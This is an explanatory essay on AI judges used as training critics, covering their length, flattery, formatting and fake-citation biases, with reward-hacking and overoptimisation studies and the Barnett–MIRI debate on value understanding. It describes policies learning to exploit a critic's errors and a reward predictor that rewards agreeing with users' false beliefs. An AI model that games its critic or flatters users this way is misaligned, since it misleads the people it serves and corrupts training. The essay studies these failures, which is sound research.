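# Whether an AI critic's exploitable errors show that it lacks understanding of human values

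## How an AI judge's scores become training rewards

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares answers from another model or from a person. Developers use AI judges to test and train language models because a judge costs far less than a panel of human raters and can mark open-ended work that has no answer key, such as a story or a reply to a medical question. Some of the mistakes AI judges make are predictable enough to exploit. For example, a judge may give an answer a higher score because it is longer or because it flatters the reader. Researchers disagree about whether such a mistake shows that the judge fails to understand what people value. The dispute matters in practice because developers use the scores as training rewards.

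Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, distinguish between judges that pick the better of two answers and judges that score a single answer. They consider the score less reliable when the judge has no reference answer, because the context around the answer can easily influence it.

A reward model is a close relative of the AI judge. To build one, engineers take a language model, replace its text output with a single score, and train it to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A reward model thus learns its standard from examples of preference, while an AI judge usually works from written instructions, often a list of criteria known as a rubric. An AI judge becomes a critic when its scores serve as the reward in training another model or the judge itself. (Reinforcement learning has an older use of the word, for a second network that estimates how much reward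 to expect. *Range-GRPO* (2026) calls a common training method "critic-free" in that older sense, even though an AI judge can perfectly well supply its rewards.)

### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method just mentioned, the policy writes several answers to each prompt. The answers differ because a language model draws each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution. The critic scores every answer, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score to get that answer's advantage. It then updates the policy to make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of the others less probable.

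Training depends only on score differences within the group. Taking two points off every answer has no effect, because the average also drops by two points, but adding two points to only some answers changes the direction of training. As *Range-GRPO* describes the method, every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so the policy gets no information about which part earned the score, and three useless sentences at the end of a correct solution get the same credit as the rest.

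Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which can magnify a small bias. Two answers with scores of 8.0 and 8.2 get advantages of −1 and +1, and so do two answers with scores of 3 and 9. So when the answers are about equally good, a slight preference for length can decide the whole update. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses a variant that leaves out the division.

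### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is what the judge consistently adds to or subtracts from a score for features that do not make the answer better. Noise is the part of the score that varies randomly.

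Suppose the policy writes two answers to a question, and the scores contain no noise. The concise answer has a quality of 8 and a bias of 0, so it scores 8. The padded answer has a quality of 7, because its point is harder to find, but the judge's bias towards length adds 2, so it scores 9. The average score is 8.5, so the advantages are −0.5 for the concise answer and +0.5 for the padded one. Training favours padding whenever the length bonus exceeds the loss in quality, so here it moves the policy towards padded answers, which raises the average score and lowers the average quality.

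If a third answer is added that is concise and more accurate, with a quality of 10 and no bias bonus, the average score rises to 9. The padded answer then has an advantage of zero, and the new answer has an advantage of +1. A biased critic can therefore still provide useful training as long as the policy can find real improvements that raise the score by more than the bonus does. Problems arise when no such improvements remain, or when padding is easier to produce.

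Noise does less damage than bias of the same size. Random scoring errors favor different kinds of answers on different prompts, so their effects largely cancel over many prompts. A bias keeps rewarding the same feature, which the policy can learn to reproduce. Wang and colleagues use the term reward hacking when the expected bias grows during training while the expected true quality stays flat or falls. They reproduced this pattern with a small policy and a judge given a known bias.

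In practice, nobody observes true quality directly during an ordinary training run, so a rising score looks the same whether the answers are improving or the model is getting better at exploiting the judge's errors. The formula also assumes that someone has decided which features count as quality. Whether length counts depends on what the person asking wanted.

### Overoptimisation

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The counterpart in training is overoptimisation, which means continuing to train after true quality starts to fall, even though the critic's score still rises. Observing it requires a proxy score, which drives the training, and a more trusted gold score, which serves only as a check.

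Later work builds on the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings would have cost too much for so many measurements, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the answer with the highest proxy score is selected. With both methods, the gold model's score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

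They tracked how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and wrote d for its square root. For best-of-n sampling the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain grows in proportion to d and the loss with its square, so the curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. (For reinforcement learning the fit was d(α − β log d).) They chose the best-of-n formula on runs with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it held when they went on to 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy helped no more than stopping early would have done.

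In the simplest case, random error alone would not make the gold score fall as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues work this out for a proxy that equals the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. For each one-point rise in the proxy score, the expected gold score rises by Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)). If the noise varies as much as the gold score, that gain is half a point. More noise makes the gain smaller but never negative. Since they did see the gold score fall, either the noise did not fit these assumptions or some of the error was systematic.

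*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how far a proxy can safely be optimised, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It finds that the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of the permitted KL divergence from the starting policy and the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. The safe distance from the starting policy therefore grows very slowly with data. Ten times as many comparisons would allow about 2.3 more nats (the unit of KL divergence), while best-of-60,000 sampling already uses about 10.

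In both studies the gold score comes from a bigger model, so the decline directly measures a departure from that model's preferences and only indirectly from people's. The theory of Aouad and colleagues also treats the proxy's weakness as a lack of information, because the proxy has been trained on too few comparisons to identify the best answers. This account is plausible for a small reward model but less obviously right for a large language model acting as judge, which has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing about good and bad answers.

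### The exploits, and how large the errors are now

An exploit is a feature of an answer that raises its score without making it better for the person who asked. The main ones are these:

- Length: the answer repeats itself or adds material of no use. A judge that scores it higher for this has a verbosity bias.
- Flattery: the answer praises the user, or agrees with a mistaken belief, at the cost of accuracy or candour. The usual term is sycophancy.
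- Confident tone: the answer states a doubtful claim without hedging.
- Formatting: headings, numbered steps and typeset equations give a wrong answer a professional look.
- Invented authority: the answer cites a book, a study or an institution that does not exist. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests judges by adding fabricated citations and scholarly jargon to incorrect answers.

To measure such errors, Ye and colleagues built CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases), a catalogue of twelve biases with a test for each. Besides padding and fake citations, it includes biases involving the order of the two answers, emotional tone, flawed reasoning, a claim that most people prefer one answer, the name of a famous model, and a judge's preference for its own writing. Most of the tests start with a pair of answers, one known to be better. They change one thing that should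 not affect the ranking, called a cue, and check whether the verdict changes.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran nine of the twelve tests, and three of their own, on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. Each judge received 13,251 altered prompts and was told to disregard the order and length of the answers. A judge's verdict may also change when the same prompt is repeated, so they counted those changes and subtracted them to get the number of verdicts that the cue itself changed. In the test with broken reasoning, the verdict should change, so they instead counted the flaws that the judge overlooked.

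| Change to the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Fake citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Fake citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| Emotional tone on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
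| Broken reasoning in the better answer | 35 | 1 | 2 to 10 |
| Mean of all twelve tests | 14.0 | 8.7 | 8.6 to 11.3 |

*Wrong reactions per 100 verdicts, beyond chance, in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues.*

The median judge of 2026 has a mean of 9.7, slightly worse than GPT-4o, but judges' biases have changed. The order of the answers, once the best-known weakness of AI judges, now hardly matters. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding and citations, whereas the 2026 judges penalize citations on either answer and padding mainly on the better one. Padding the better answer lowers the median judge's accuracy from 97% to 85%. Adding a fake citation to the worse answer raises accuracy from 67% to 89%, and adding one to the better answer lowers it from 67% to 31%, so the citation sways the verdict in both cases.

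Distrusting these citations may be sound judgement rather than an error, because all of them were invented and some were implausible. Lukassen and colleagues say that only a test with real citations could settle the question. The largest effect may also partly reflect sound judgement, because GPT-4-Turbo may have made the answers somewhat less clear when it rewrote them in a sad, angry, fearful or cheerful tone.

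The figures are an incomplete guide for a critic because all the tests compare two answers, whereas GRPO needs a score for each, and a cue can move a score without reversing a verdict. Lukassen and colleagues could see such shifts in typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text. In four of the tests, including those for citations and emotional tone, the median model kept its verdict but shifted its probability by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts. In training, such a shift would directly affect the advantage.

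The comparison does not include flattery, formatting or confident tone. *JudgeProfile* (2026) correlates judges' preferences with attributes of the answers, and finds the strongest link for assertiveness (0.149), a weaker one for formatting (0.112) and almost none for sycophancy (0.018). But depth and specificity rank almost as high as assertiveness, and a correlation cannot distinguish a preference for confident answers from a preference for answers that are confident because they are right.

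### What the errors might show

One prompt in the comparison asks an AI assistant how far it is from Paris and claims that 90% of people prefer the worse of two replies. Claude Sonnet 5.5, acting as the judge, answered that popularity doesn't measure accuracy and chose the better reply. Across all the prompts with claimed majorities, it still changed about 6 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance. A judge can evidently state the right principle in one case and depart from it in another, which makes its errors hard to interpret.

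At least three explanations fit the scores of the judge that gave 9 to the padded answer and 8 to the concise one. It may lack the knowledge that readers dislike filler and have simply learned to reward length. It may have that knowledge but score by something else, in which case it would identify the padding correctly if asked directly, and better training data on what people value would not help. Or its knowledge may be partial, enough to catch crude repetition in a familiar kind of answer but not enough to notice a polished paragraph that adds nothing.

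## What understanding human values could mean for a judge

A wrong score proves ignorance only if some further assumptions hold. For the judge that gave 9 to the padded answer and 8 to the concise one, the full argument is:

1. The judge scores the padded answer above the concise one.
2. The concise answer serves people better.
3. A judge that understood human values would score the concise answer higher.
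4. Therefore, the judge does not understand human values.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise, and testing each premise requires different evidence.

### Where the argument can fail

The judge may not prefer the padded answer, since the difference between a single 9 and a single 8 could be noise. If the average gap disappears when the request is repeated many times, the claim that the judge scores the padded answer higher is wrong. Some current judges may have no such gap, since the 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested were rarely misled by padding on the worse answer.

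The concise answer also may not serve people better. Suppose a beginner asked the question, and the paragraph an expert would call filler explains a term the beginner did not know. The longer answer is then better for that person, and whoever labelled the pair made the mistake. Showing this requires evidence about the people who asked, which the judge's scores cannot provide.

Most of the dispute concerns the assumption that a judge with the right understanding would have given the right score. A single judge that knows readers dislike filler but still scores the padded answer higher would refute this as a strict rule. Such a judge might overlook the padding in a long prompt. Its rubric might award a point for every relevant fact, in which case a human examiner who had to follow the same rubric would also give the padded answer more marks, even while preferring the short one. Or the judge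 might have picked up a tendency to reward length despite what it knows.

A defender of the argument can make the weaker claim that a judge with understanding would *usually* score the concise answer higher. The error is then evidence of ignorance, but its strength depends on how often judges with the knowledge make the same mistake. Suppose judges without the knowledge favour the padded answer in 50% of such pairs, and judges with it do so in 10%. One wrong verdict then multiplies the odds of ignorance by five, which raises a 50% probability of ignorance to about 83%. But if judges with the knowledge also favour the padded answer half the time, because they score by something else, the verdict is no evidence of ignorance. We can't determine which case applies from the judge's error rate alone.

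Even if we grant every premise, a judge's failure to notice filler is little evidence that it misunderstands other human values. People value honesty, kindness, safety and many other things besides brevity, and a judge that misses filler might still reliably mark down cruel or dangerous answers.

### Stating, recognising, using and caring

Whether a judge understands human values depends on what "understand" means, because a judge can meet one meaning and fail another. For example, a judge can say that padding wastes the reader's time and correctly mark the last three sentences of an answer as padding, but still give that answer a higher score than a concise rival.

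The judge can state the norm. That is weak evidence of understanding, because advice against padding appears in countless guides to writing and a language model could reproduce it without being able to apply it. (Some researchers speak of "Potemkin understanding" when a model explains a concept correctly and then misapplies it.)

The judge can also recognise a breach of the norm, which is harder because no style guide mentions these three sentences. But one correct label could come from a crude rule such as "long answers are padded". To rule that out, a tester would add long answers in which every sentence is needed and check that the judge does not mark them as padded.

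The judge appears not to use the norm when it scores, but the highest score does not quite establish this. The padding may have lowered the answer's score while another merit raised it by more. Deleting the three sentences and having the judge score the answer again would test this. If the score rises from 9 to 9.5, the judge did count the padding against the answer, though perhaps too lightly. If it falls to 8, the judge was rewarding the padding. And if the answer was better than its rival despite the padding, there was no error.

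Whether the judge cares about sparing the reader is harder to test. Caring about a norm, rather than just applying it, would presumably mean keeping to it when the instructions or the rewards change. An examiner can apply a marking scheme faithfully for years without caring about it. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) notes that it is philosophically unclear how to determine the content of a system's values from its physical or computational structure. It is also unclear how to determine it from a list of scores.

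These abilities don't have to develop in a fixed order. A reward model that outputs only a score can't state a norm or point to a breach, but it may still reliably apply a norm of concision by scoring concise answers higher. The judge in the example shows the opposite pattern, since it can express the norm but doesn't reliably apply it.

The argument from error assumes that a judge that understands human values would score correctly. If understanding means being able to state the norm and recognise a breach, the judge does understand, and its wrong score is a counterexample to that assumption. If understanding requires that the norm determine the score, the assumption is true by definition, but then the conclusion that the judge lacks understanding only repeats that it scored wrongly and no longer implies any gap in what it knows.

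One could argue that understanding a norm requires acting on it, so someone who can define fairness but never treats anyone fairly hasn't understood it. This argument has some merit, but a judge that marks the three useless sentences is already applying the norm against padding, so the argument needs a reason why the score matters more than the marking. For a critic, the obvious reason is practical, because the policy learns from the score and never sees the judge's remarks about padding. That makes the judge a bad critic even if it understands the norm.

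### Barnett's value function

Matthew Barnett started a debate on closely related questions in 2023 with an essay on the online forum LessWrong. He criticized the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and particularly Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. They had often used stories about wishes that go wrong to explain the difficulty of alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people intend. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, you want your mother to survive a fire, but you wish for her to get further from the centre of the building, and a genie can grant your wish by throwing her out of the building. In a talk by Soares, Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room because the order left out other things Mickey cared about.

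Barnett observed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, usually did what users meant, unlike the genie or the broom, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He claimed that its answers about which outcomes are good were about as reliable as an ordinary person's, and he thought MIRI's writers should conclude that alignment was easier than they had expected.

Barnett's argument depends on a distinction between a model that understands human values and a value function that people can call. A model might fully understand what people value and still lie about it or say nothing. A value function takes a description of an outcome and returns a judgement of how good it is, in a form that a programmer can connect to another system. Barnett claimed that GPT-4 was on its way to providing such a function, and that engineers would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good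 and use the reply. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

An AI critic is nearly what Barnett described, since a training algorithm acts directly on its scores. But the judge in the padding example can be used as two different functions. It correctly says whether an answer contains filler when asked directly, but gives the wrong score when asked to rate the answer. Barnett's evidence, mainly sensible replies to direct questions and instructions, supports the idea that a good value function can be extracted from a language model somehow, but leaves open whether asking for a score out of ten will do it.

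Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the old argument. He said he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. The complexity of human wishes mattered, he argued, because it makes them harder to get into an AI's preferences, which is a different task from getting them into its predictions. Barnett answered that he had explicitly said the same about MIRI's views on understanding, and that his point was about the callable function. Much of the exchange was about who had claimed what and when.

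Another participant questioned Yudkowsky's distinction, asking how anyone knows that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and does not have them, and what observation would settle it. A commenter called Max H gave a partial answer. He would accept that a complete emulation of a human brain cared about things, but he doubted that current language models had the kind of structure that caring requires. Vojta Kovarik, who shared MIRI's view of where the difficulty lies, thought the models did already care about people's preferences, but not robustly. They might also care about other things, they might generalise to winning approval, and their concern might give way under stronger optimisation. On this view, the judge in the example could care about brevity but also about something else that outweighs it when the judge assigns the score.

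The sharpest objection to Barnett's proposal was that a programmer can also write a few lines of code that dial a random number and ask whoever answers what is good, and nobody would say that this makes alignment much easier. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows almost nothing about the decision, whereas a language model can take in the whole context. That reply seems right for a critic, which reads the full answer and can do so many thousands of times a day. Even so, the comparison shows that any function used this way must give verdicts that remain correct for whatever the calling system goes on to produce.

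Soares made that condition central. He recalled predicting in 2021 or 2022 that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions, so GPT-4's good answers did not surprise him and he saw little evidence in them. The hard part, in his view, is to single out something that remains worth pursuing when a powerful system optimises for it, and nobody achieves that by answering moral dilemmas as well as an average person. He expected bad results from strong optimisation towards GPT-4's concept of the moral, even if engineers could locate that concept inside the model. (He also considered this the smaller difficulty, and guessed that being able to aim an AI at any chosen goal was 80% or more of the whole problem.)

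Barnett and Soares may both be right about a given judge. It could rank nearly every pair of answers from normal use as ordinary people would, and still give high scores to the odd answers that a policy discovers after long training. Whether such a failure counts against the judge's understanding depends on whether understanding requires grading accurately even when answers are optimised to exploit the judge.

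### Ordinary judgements and idealised values

One contributor thought that the two sides misunderstood each other because they meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most of the commenters meant what you learn by asking people what they value and what they would do in various situations. Yudkowsky and Soares meant something closer to Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). CEV is roughly what people would want if they were wiser and had reflected longer, counting only the wishes that are shared across different people and different ways of extrapolating.

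GPT-4 can report values in the ordinary sense, and so can almost anyone. Working out values in the idealised sense would require a system to deliberate about morality and come up with new concepts, which the same contributor considered about as hard as original work in science. He also doubted that the idealised definition was coherent. Soares held that the facts about which distant futures a person values depend on how the person reflects, resolves inner conflicts and does philosophy, and are not stored in the mind as a simple concept like "tree".

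Barnett accepted that the full problem, as Yudkowsky conceived it, involved idealised values, but he pointed out that Yudkowsky himself advised building AI systems for limited tasks first. A system meant to cure cancer needs to know that it must not kill the patients, but it does not need a complete theory of the good. Barnett saw GPT-4 as substantial progress towards meeting this lower standard for describing what people want.

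Grading everyday answers is, if anything, a more modest task than curing cancer. A judge can recognise three useless sentences without knowing what humanity would want after centuries of reflection. The difficulty of working out such idealised values therefore doesn't excuse a judge's error about padding. Nor does handling padding well show that a judge could work those values out.

The choice of meaning starts to affect the verdict when a judge rewards flattery. Suppose a man asks for comments on a business plan. He prefers a reply that calls it brilliant to a candid one, but a year later, after losing his savings, he wishes he had received the candid reply. The judge that rewards the flattering reply has made no mistake if what serves him is what he would choose on the spot, but it is wrong if what serves him is what he would choose with better information.

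The second view does not require CEV. Bridgers, replying to a reader on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, grants that people can be inaccurate about their own underlying values, for instance when they are short of time, lack expertise or face the wrong incentives. She and her co-authors treat this as separate from the question of what makes something a human value. So people can be the final authority on what they value and still misreport it in hasty ratings. The informed judgement of ordinary people is then a usable standard between quick ratings and idealised volition, and flattery is clearly an exploit by that standard.

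Soares similarly distinguished what people value from what they give a thumbs-up. He recalled Yudkowsky's suggestion that a clever AI could test which of the two its training had rewarded by producing something that only looks good to people and seeing whether they approve of it. A judge that scored by what gets a thumbs-up could likewise know a great deal about people and still be wrong about the business plan.

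Which of these standards a judge should follow is a separate question from how well it follows one. Petersen describes choosing which values a machine should learn as a distinctly ethical problem. Developers settle part of that problem when they write a judge's rubric, even if they don't see it as an ethical one.

### The world model and the reward predictor

A more recent post, *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?*, which Towards Keeperhood published on LessWrong in January 2026, gives a reason to expect a system's evaluations to diverge from its knowledge. The post describes a hypothetical chatbot with separate parts. One part proposes a text, and another, the world model, predicts how the user will respond. A third part uses the world model's internal state to estimate how much reward the text will earn from a human rater. The post calls this third part the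 critic, in the older sense of the word, but "reward predictor" is less confusing here.

Honesty is the post's main example. The reward predictor could learn to lower its estimate whenever a text contradicts what the world model represents as true. That would work fairly well, because raters punish falsehoods they notice. But the world model also represents what the user believes, so the predictor could instead lower its estimate whenever a text contradicts those beliefs. If a user thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia and gives a bad rating to anyone who says Canberra, only the second rule predicts the rating correctly. Since the second rule forecasts reward better and is about as simple as the first, training will tend to favour it. The resulting system contains the correct answer but assigns a higher value to the incorrect one.

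A comment under the post uses the natural abstraction hypothesis to explain why the two parts should differ in this way. The hypothesis holds that many kinds of minds, human and artificial, will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts because the concepts reflect structure in the world. *The Plan*, in its 2025 update, illustrates this with a gas. After a short time, the gas's energy, number of particles and volume summarise everything that can still help predict its motion, whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

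According to the comment, the hypothesis applies mainly to the world model. A world model is trained to match its environment, so it learns the environment's structure, while a reward predictor is trained only to match the reward. The predictor inherits the world model's concepts, since those are the only ones it can use, and it may also learn any structure in the reward itself. But a reward is a single number, which provides much less to learn from than, say, an image. The commenter sees this as one instance of a general pattern in which reality constrains a system's beliefs far more tightly than its values.

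According to a reply to the comment, the signal may be less poor than it seems, because single numbers can convey a lot over a whole course of training if an intelligent system assigns them by rich criteria in a varied environment. One example is language models that judge answers by whatever written standards they are given, including ethical ones they know from pretraining. This argument rests on the unstated assumption that an AI critic's knowledge affects its scores, which the padding example puts in doubt.

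The argument does not carry over directly to a language model that is only prompted to judge. Towards Keeperhood states that current language models have no separate world model and reward predictor, and that they start from human reasoning, whereas the predictor in the example learns from scratch. When a prompted judge writes "9", the number comes from the same network that contains the model's knowledge of what padding is, and no component of that network was trained only to predict rewards.

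Two weaker versions of the worry remain. The first concerns the further training on human preferences that developers usually give a chat model after pretraining. If the raters liked long answers, this stage may have left the model with a tendency to favour length that also affects its scores, even though it still knows about padding. The second version could arise from pretraining alone. Pretraining teaches a language model to predict human text, which includes the work of reviewers and essay markers who were sometimes impressed by length. A model that accurately predicts a typical marker's score, instead of judging the work itself, will reproduce the marker's mistakes even though its knowledge about people is correct.

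The argument fits a reward model much better. Stephen McAleese, another participant in the Barnett debate, cited an earlier paper's remark that a reward model should contain all the knowledge in the language model it starts from. But the reward model may not use its knowledge about padding if length predicts people's preferences well enough.

It also fits the policy. A policy trained against a critic gets more reward by anticipating the critic's mistakes than by writing what people want, just as a strategy in the post that accounts for the raters' mistakes outperforms a sincerely helpful one. This can happen even if both the policy and the critic could explain what is wrong with padding.

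## When a preference for long or flattering answers is an error

When a judge gives 9 to a padded answer and 8 to a concise one, the gap can have at least four causes, which look the same in a table of scores:

- Bias: the judge rewards length itself.
- A legitimate preference for fuller answers: the extra sentences tell the reader something useful, and the judge gives credit for it.
- A different weighting: judge and reader agree that one answer is more thorough and the other quicker to read, but disagree about which matters more.
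- Noise: a second run might reverse the scores.

Flattery raises the same problem, because a friendly reply is sometimes what the person wanted.

### Noise

Noise has to come first, since there is no point in explaining a preference that disappears on the next run. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. The flip rate is the share of runs that depart from the judge's most common verdict:

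flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict) / (all runs)

The average was 13.6%, but most questions were much more stable than that and a few were hardly stable at all. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while each judge had eight questions above 20%. The worst question reached 46% for GPT-4o-mini and 56% for GPT-4.1-mini. (A flip rate can exceed 50% because the judge may also declare a tie.)

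Verdicts are probably more consistent in ordinary grading than in Yagubyan's test. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the judges had little difference in quality to detect. The answers also swapped places at random between runs, so some of the flips came from a preference for whichever answer came first, not from chance. The average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was set to zero.

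Scores out of ten vary too. When a judge scored the same answer repeatedly, the standard deviation was about 0.6 points. The difference between two single scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.85, so a judge that rates two answers the same on average will still quite often score them a full point apart. A single 9 and a single 8 are therefore weak evidence that the judge prefers one answer. If the judge scores each answer five times, the 95% margin for the difference between the averages shrinks to about 0.75, so a one-point gap is larger than chance would usually produce.

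Yagubyan found that, for verdicts between two answers, a majority vote over 11 runs matched the 50-run majority 95% of the time on average, although the least stable questions needed far more runs. Repeating a single prompt can also miss instability caused by its wording. Two prompts with the same meaning but different wording produced different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases.

Repetition removes only noise. Averaging a biased judge's scores makes the wrong score look very precise.

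### Length and information

Longer answers usually contain more information, so a judge that rewards information will appear to reward length. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the two by splitting the quality that a judge sees in an answer into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers whatever makes an answer acceptable regardless of its length, such as being correct, consistent and inoffensive. Information mass is the amount of content, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer can't be predicted from the question. Pasting the same text three times triples the length but adds almost no information mass.

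They tested the idea by having GPT-4 judge its own ordinary answers against answers it wrote under special instructions. If an instruction made no difference, the answers written under it would win 50% of the time. In one experiment, they kept information mass about the same and varied desirability. Answers pasted three times won less than half of their comparisons, and long answers full of broad, unrelated details did much worse than the ordinary ones. In the other experiment, they did not constrain desirability and asked for more or less detail. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

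So this judge rewarded detail but not length as such, since it marked down repetition and rambling. Telling GPT-4 to write richly detailed, relevant and logical answers raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70% on AlpacaEval, a standard set of 805 instructions.

That rise is an improvement if people wanted the detail and an exploit if they did not, but the formula cannot show which it is. Hu and colleagues define desirability as the probability that the judge will accept an answer, so their decomposition describes what the judge rewards, whether or not the judge is right. Unrequested content also adds to entropy. In one of their examples, a user asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred a very long discussion of context and nuance, while people preferred a more concise reply.

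One remedy for a critic's preference for long answers is to compare answers of similar length. This prevents a model from winning just by writing more, but it also withholds credit from a longer answer that deserves it.

### Padded and truncated answers

A more direct test is to lengthen an answer without improving it. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178, elaborating without adding new facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1.

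A judge could get a low score on this test by favoring short answers. Soumik therefore added 25 pairs in which the longer answer was better. He made the shorter answers by cutting off full answers of about 485 words at the end of a sentence, leaving about 40% of the text.

| Judge | Padded pairs, simple prompt | Padded pairs, step-by-step reasoning | Chose the complete answer over the truncated one | Chose markdown over plain prose |
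|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% | 83% |
| Two people | – | – | – | 57% |

*Preferences of five judges in the tests by Soumik. The last two columns use the simple prompt, and the markdown column covers 30 pairs.*

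Under the simple prompt, three judges preferred the longer answer in the padded pairs, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. All five nearly always chose the complete answer over the truncated one, which rules out a general preference for brevity in Claude and GPT-4o. The truncation test is much weaker evidence about the other three, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would pass it perfectly. Their bias scores are better evidence that they respond to something besides length, because the scores are well below +1, which is what such a judge would get.

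With only 50 padded pairs, the smaller scores are uncertain. Claude's −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one, which could easily be chance unless it called most of the pairs ties. Llama's +0.44 means it chose the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter one, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

It is less clear that the extra words were padding. No person compared these pairs, and a 64-word answer may well benefit from some elaboration, even if the elaboration adds no new facts. According to the paper, the model's "expansion" was also shorter than the original in 16 of the 50 pairs. The score is based on which answer is actually longer, so in those pairs choosing the original counted as a preference for length.

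A preference for longer answers may not be simply a bias. When the prompt required the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, GPT-4o went from neutral on length to clearly preferring longer answers, and Claude lost its slight preference for shorter ones. Yet the same instruction raised Claude's agreement with human raters from 58% to 65% on MT-Bench, a separate set of answer pairs with human preferences. Perhaps careful reading reveals real merit in some of the longer answers, or perhaps the human raters like length too.

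A prompt's criteria can also favor long answers without mentioning length. Another of Soumik's prompts combined step-by-step reasoning with a rubric of five criteria, including completeness and depth of reasoning. With this prompt, Claude's score rose to +0.14, perhaps because Claude was following the rubric.

### The check on formatting

Soumik showed five judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of them clearly preferred markdown. To find out whether readers share that preference, Soumik and a volunteer went through 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather read and use. They chose markdown in 57% of cases, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges and 53% for the fifth, GPT-4o.

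This is the right kind of comparison, but it is very small. Soumik dropped a third participant who had clicked "Response 1" for every pair, which left two raters, one of them Soumik himself. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what they would have by choosing at random. The 57% may therefore reflect indifference more than a mild preference for markdown. If readers are indifferent, a judge that consistently picks the markdown version does them no harm in any single case, but it would still push a policy towards headings and bullet points during training.

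The judges' preference for markdown also varied by topic. Claude always chose it for mathematics and factual questions but had no overall preference in creative writing. That is roughly what you'd expect from a judge that responds to readability, since steps and lists help more in a calculation than in a story. Thirty pairs cannot show whether readers' preferences vary by topic in the same way, and none of the pairs tested length.

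### Agreement on qualities, disagreement on the winner

Two careful readers can agree on every difference between two answers and still prefer different ones. *JudgeProfile* separates a judge's perception (which answer it finds warmer, clearer or more detailed) from its prioritisation (how much each quality counts towards the verdict). The researchers collected both from 21 language models and, for 23 cases, from seven people.

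In one case, a user asks how to tell a partner company that the user's team would like to draft their contract. Answer A is a long, courteous email and answer B a short, businesslike one. All seven people found A warmer and B more direct, as did every model that gave a consistent answer (18 on warmth, 17 on directness). But the models preferred A by 15 to 6, while the people preferred B by 4 to 3.

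This case is good evidence that the models and the people noticed the same qualities, but it barely supports the claim that the models rewarded length and politeness against human wishes, or that their choice was wrong. The people split 4 to 3, so one changed vote would have given them the same majority as the models, and seven people tossing coins would split 4 to 3 more often than not. The dataset also cuts A off in mid-sentence, which may have counted against it.

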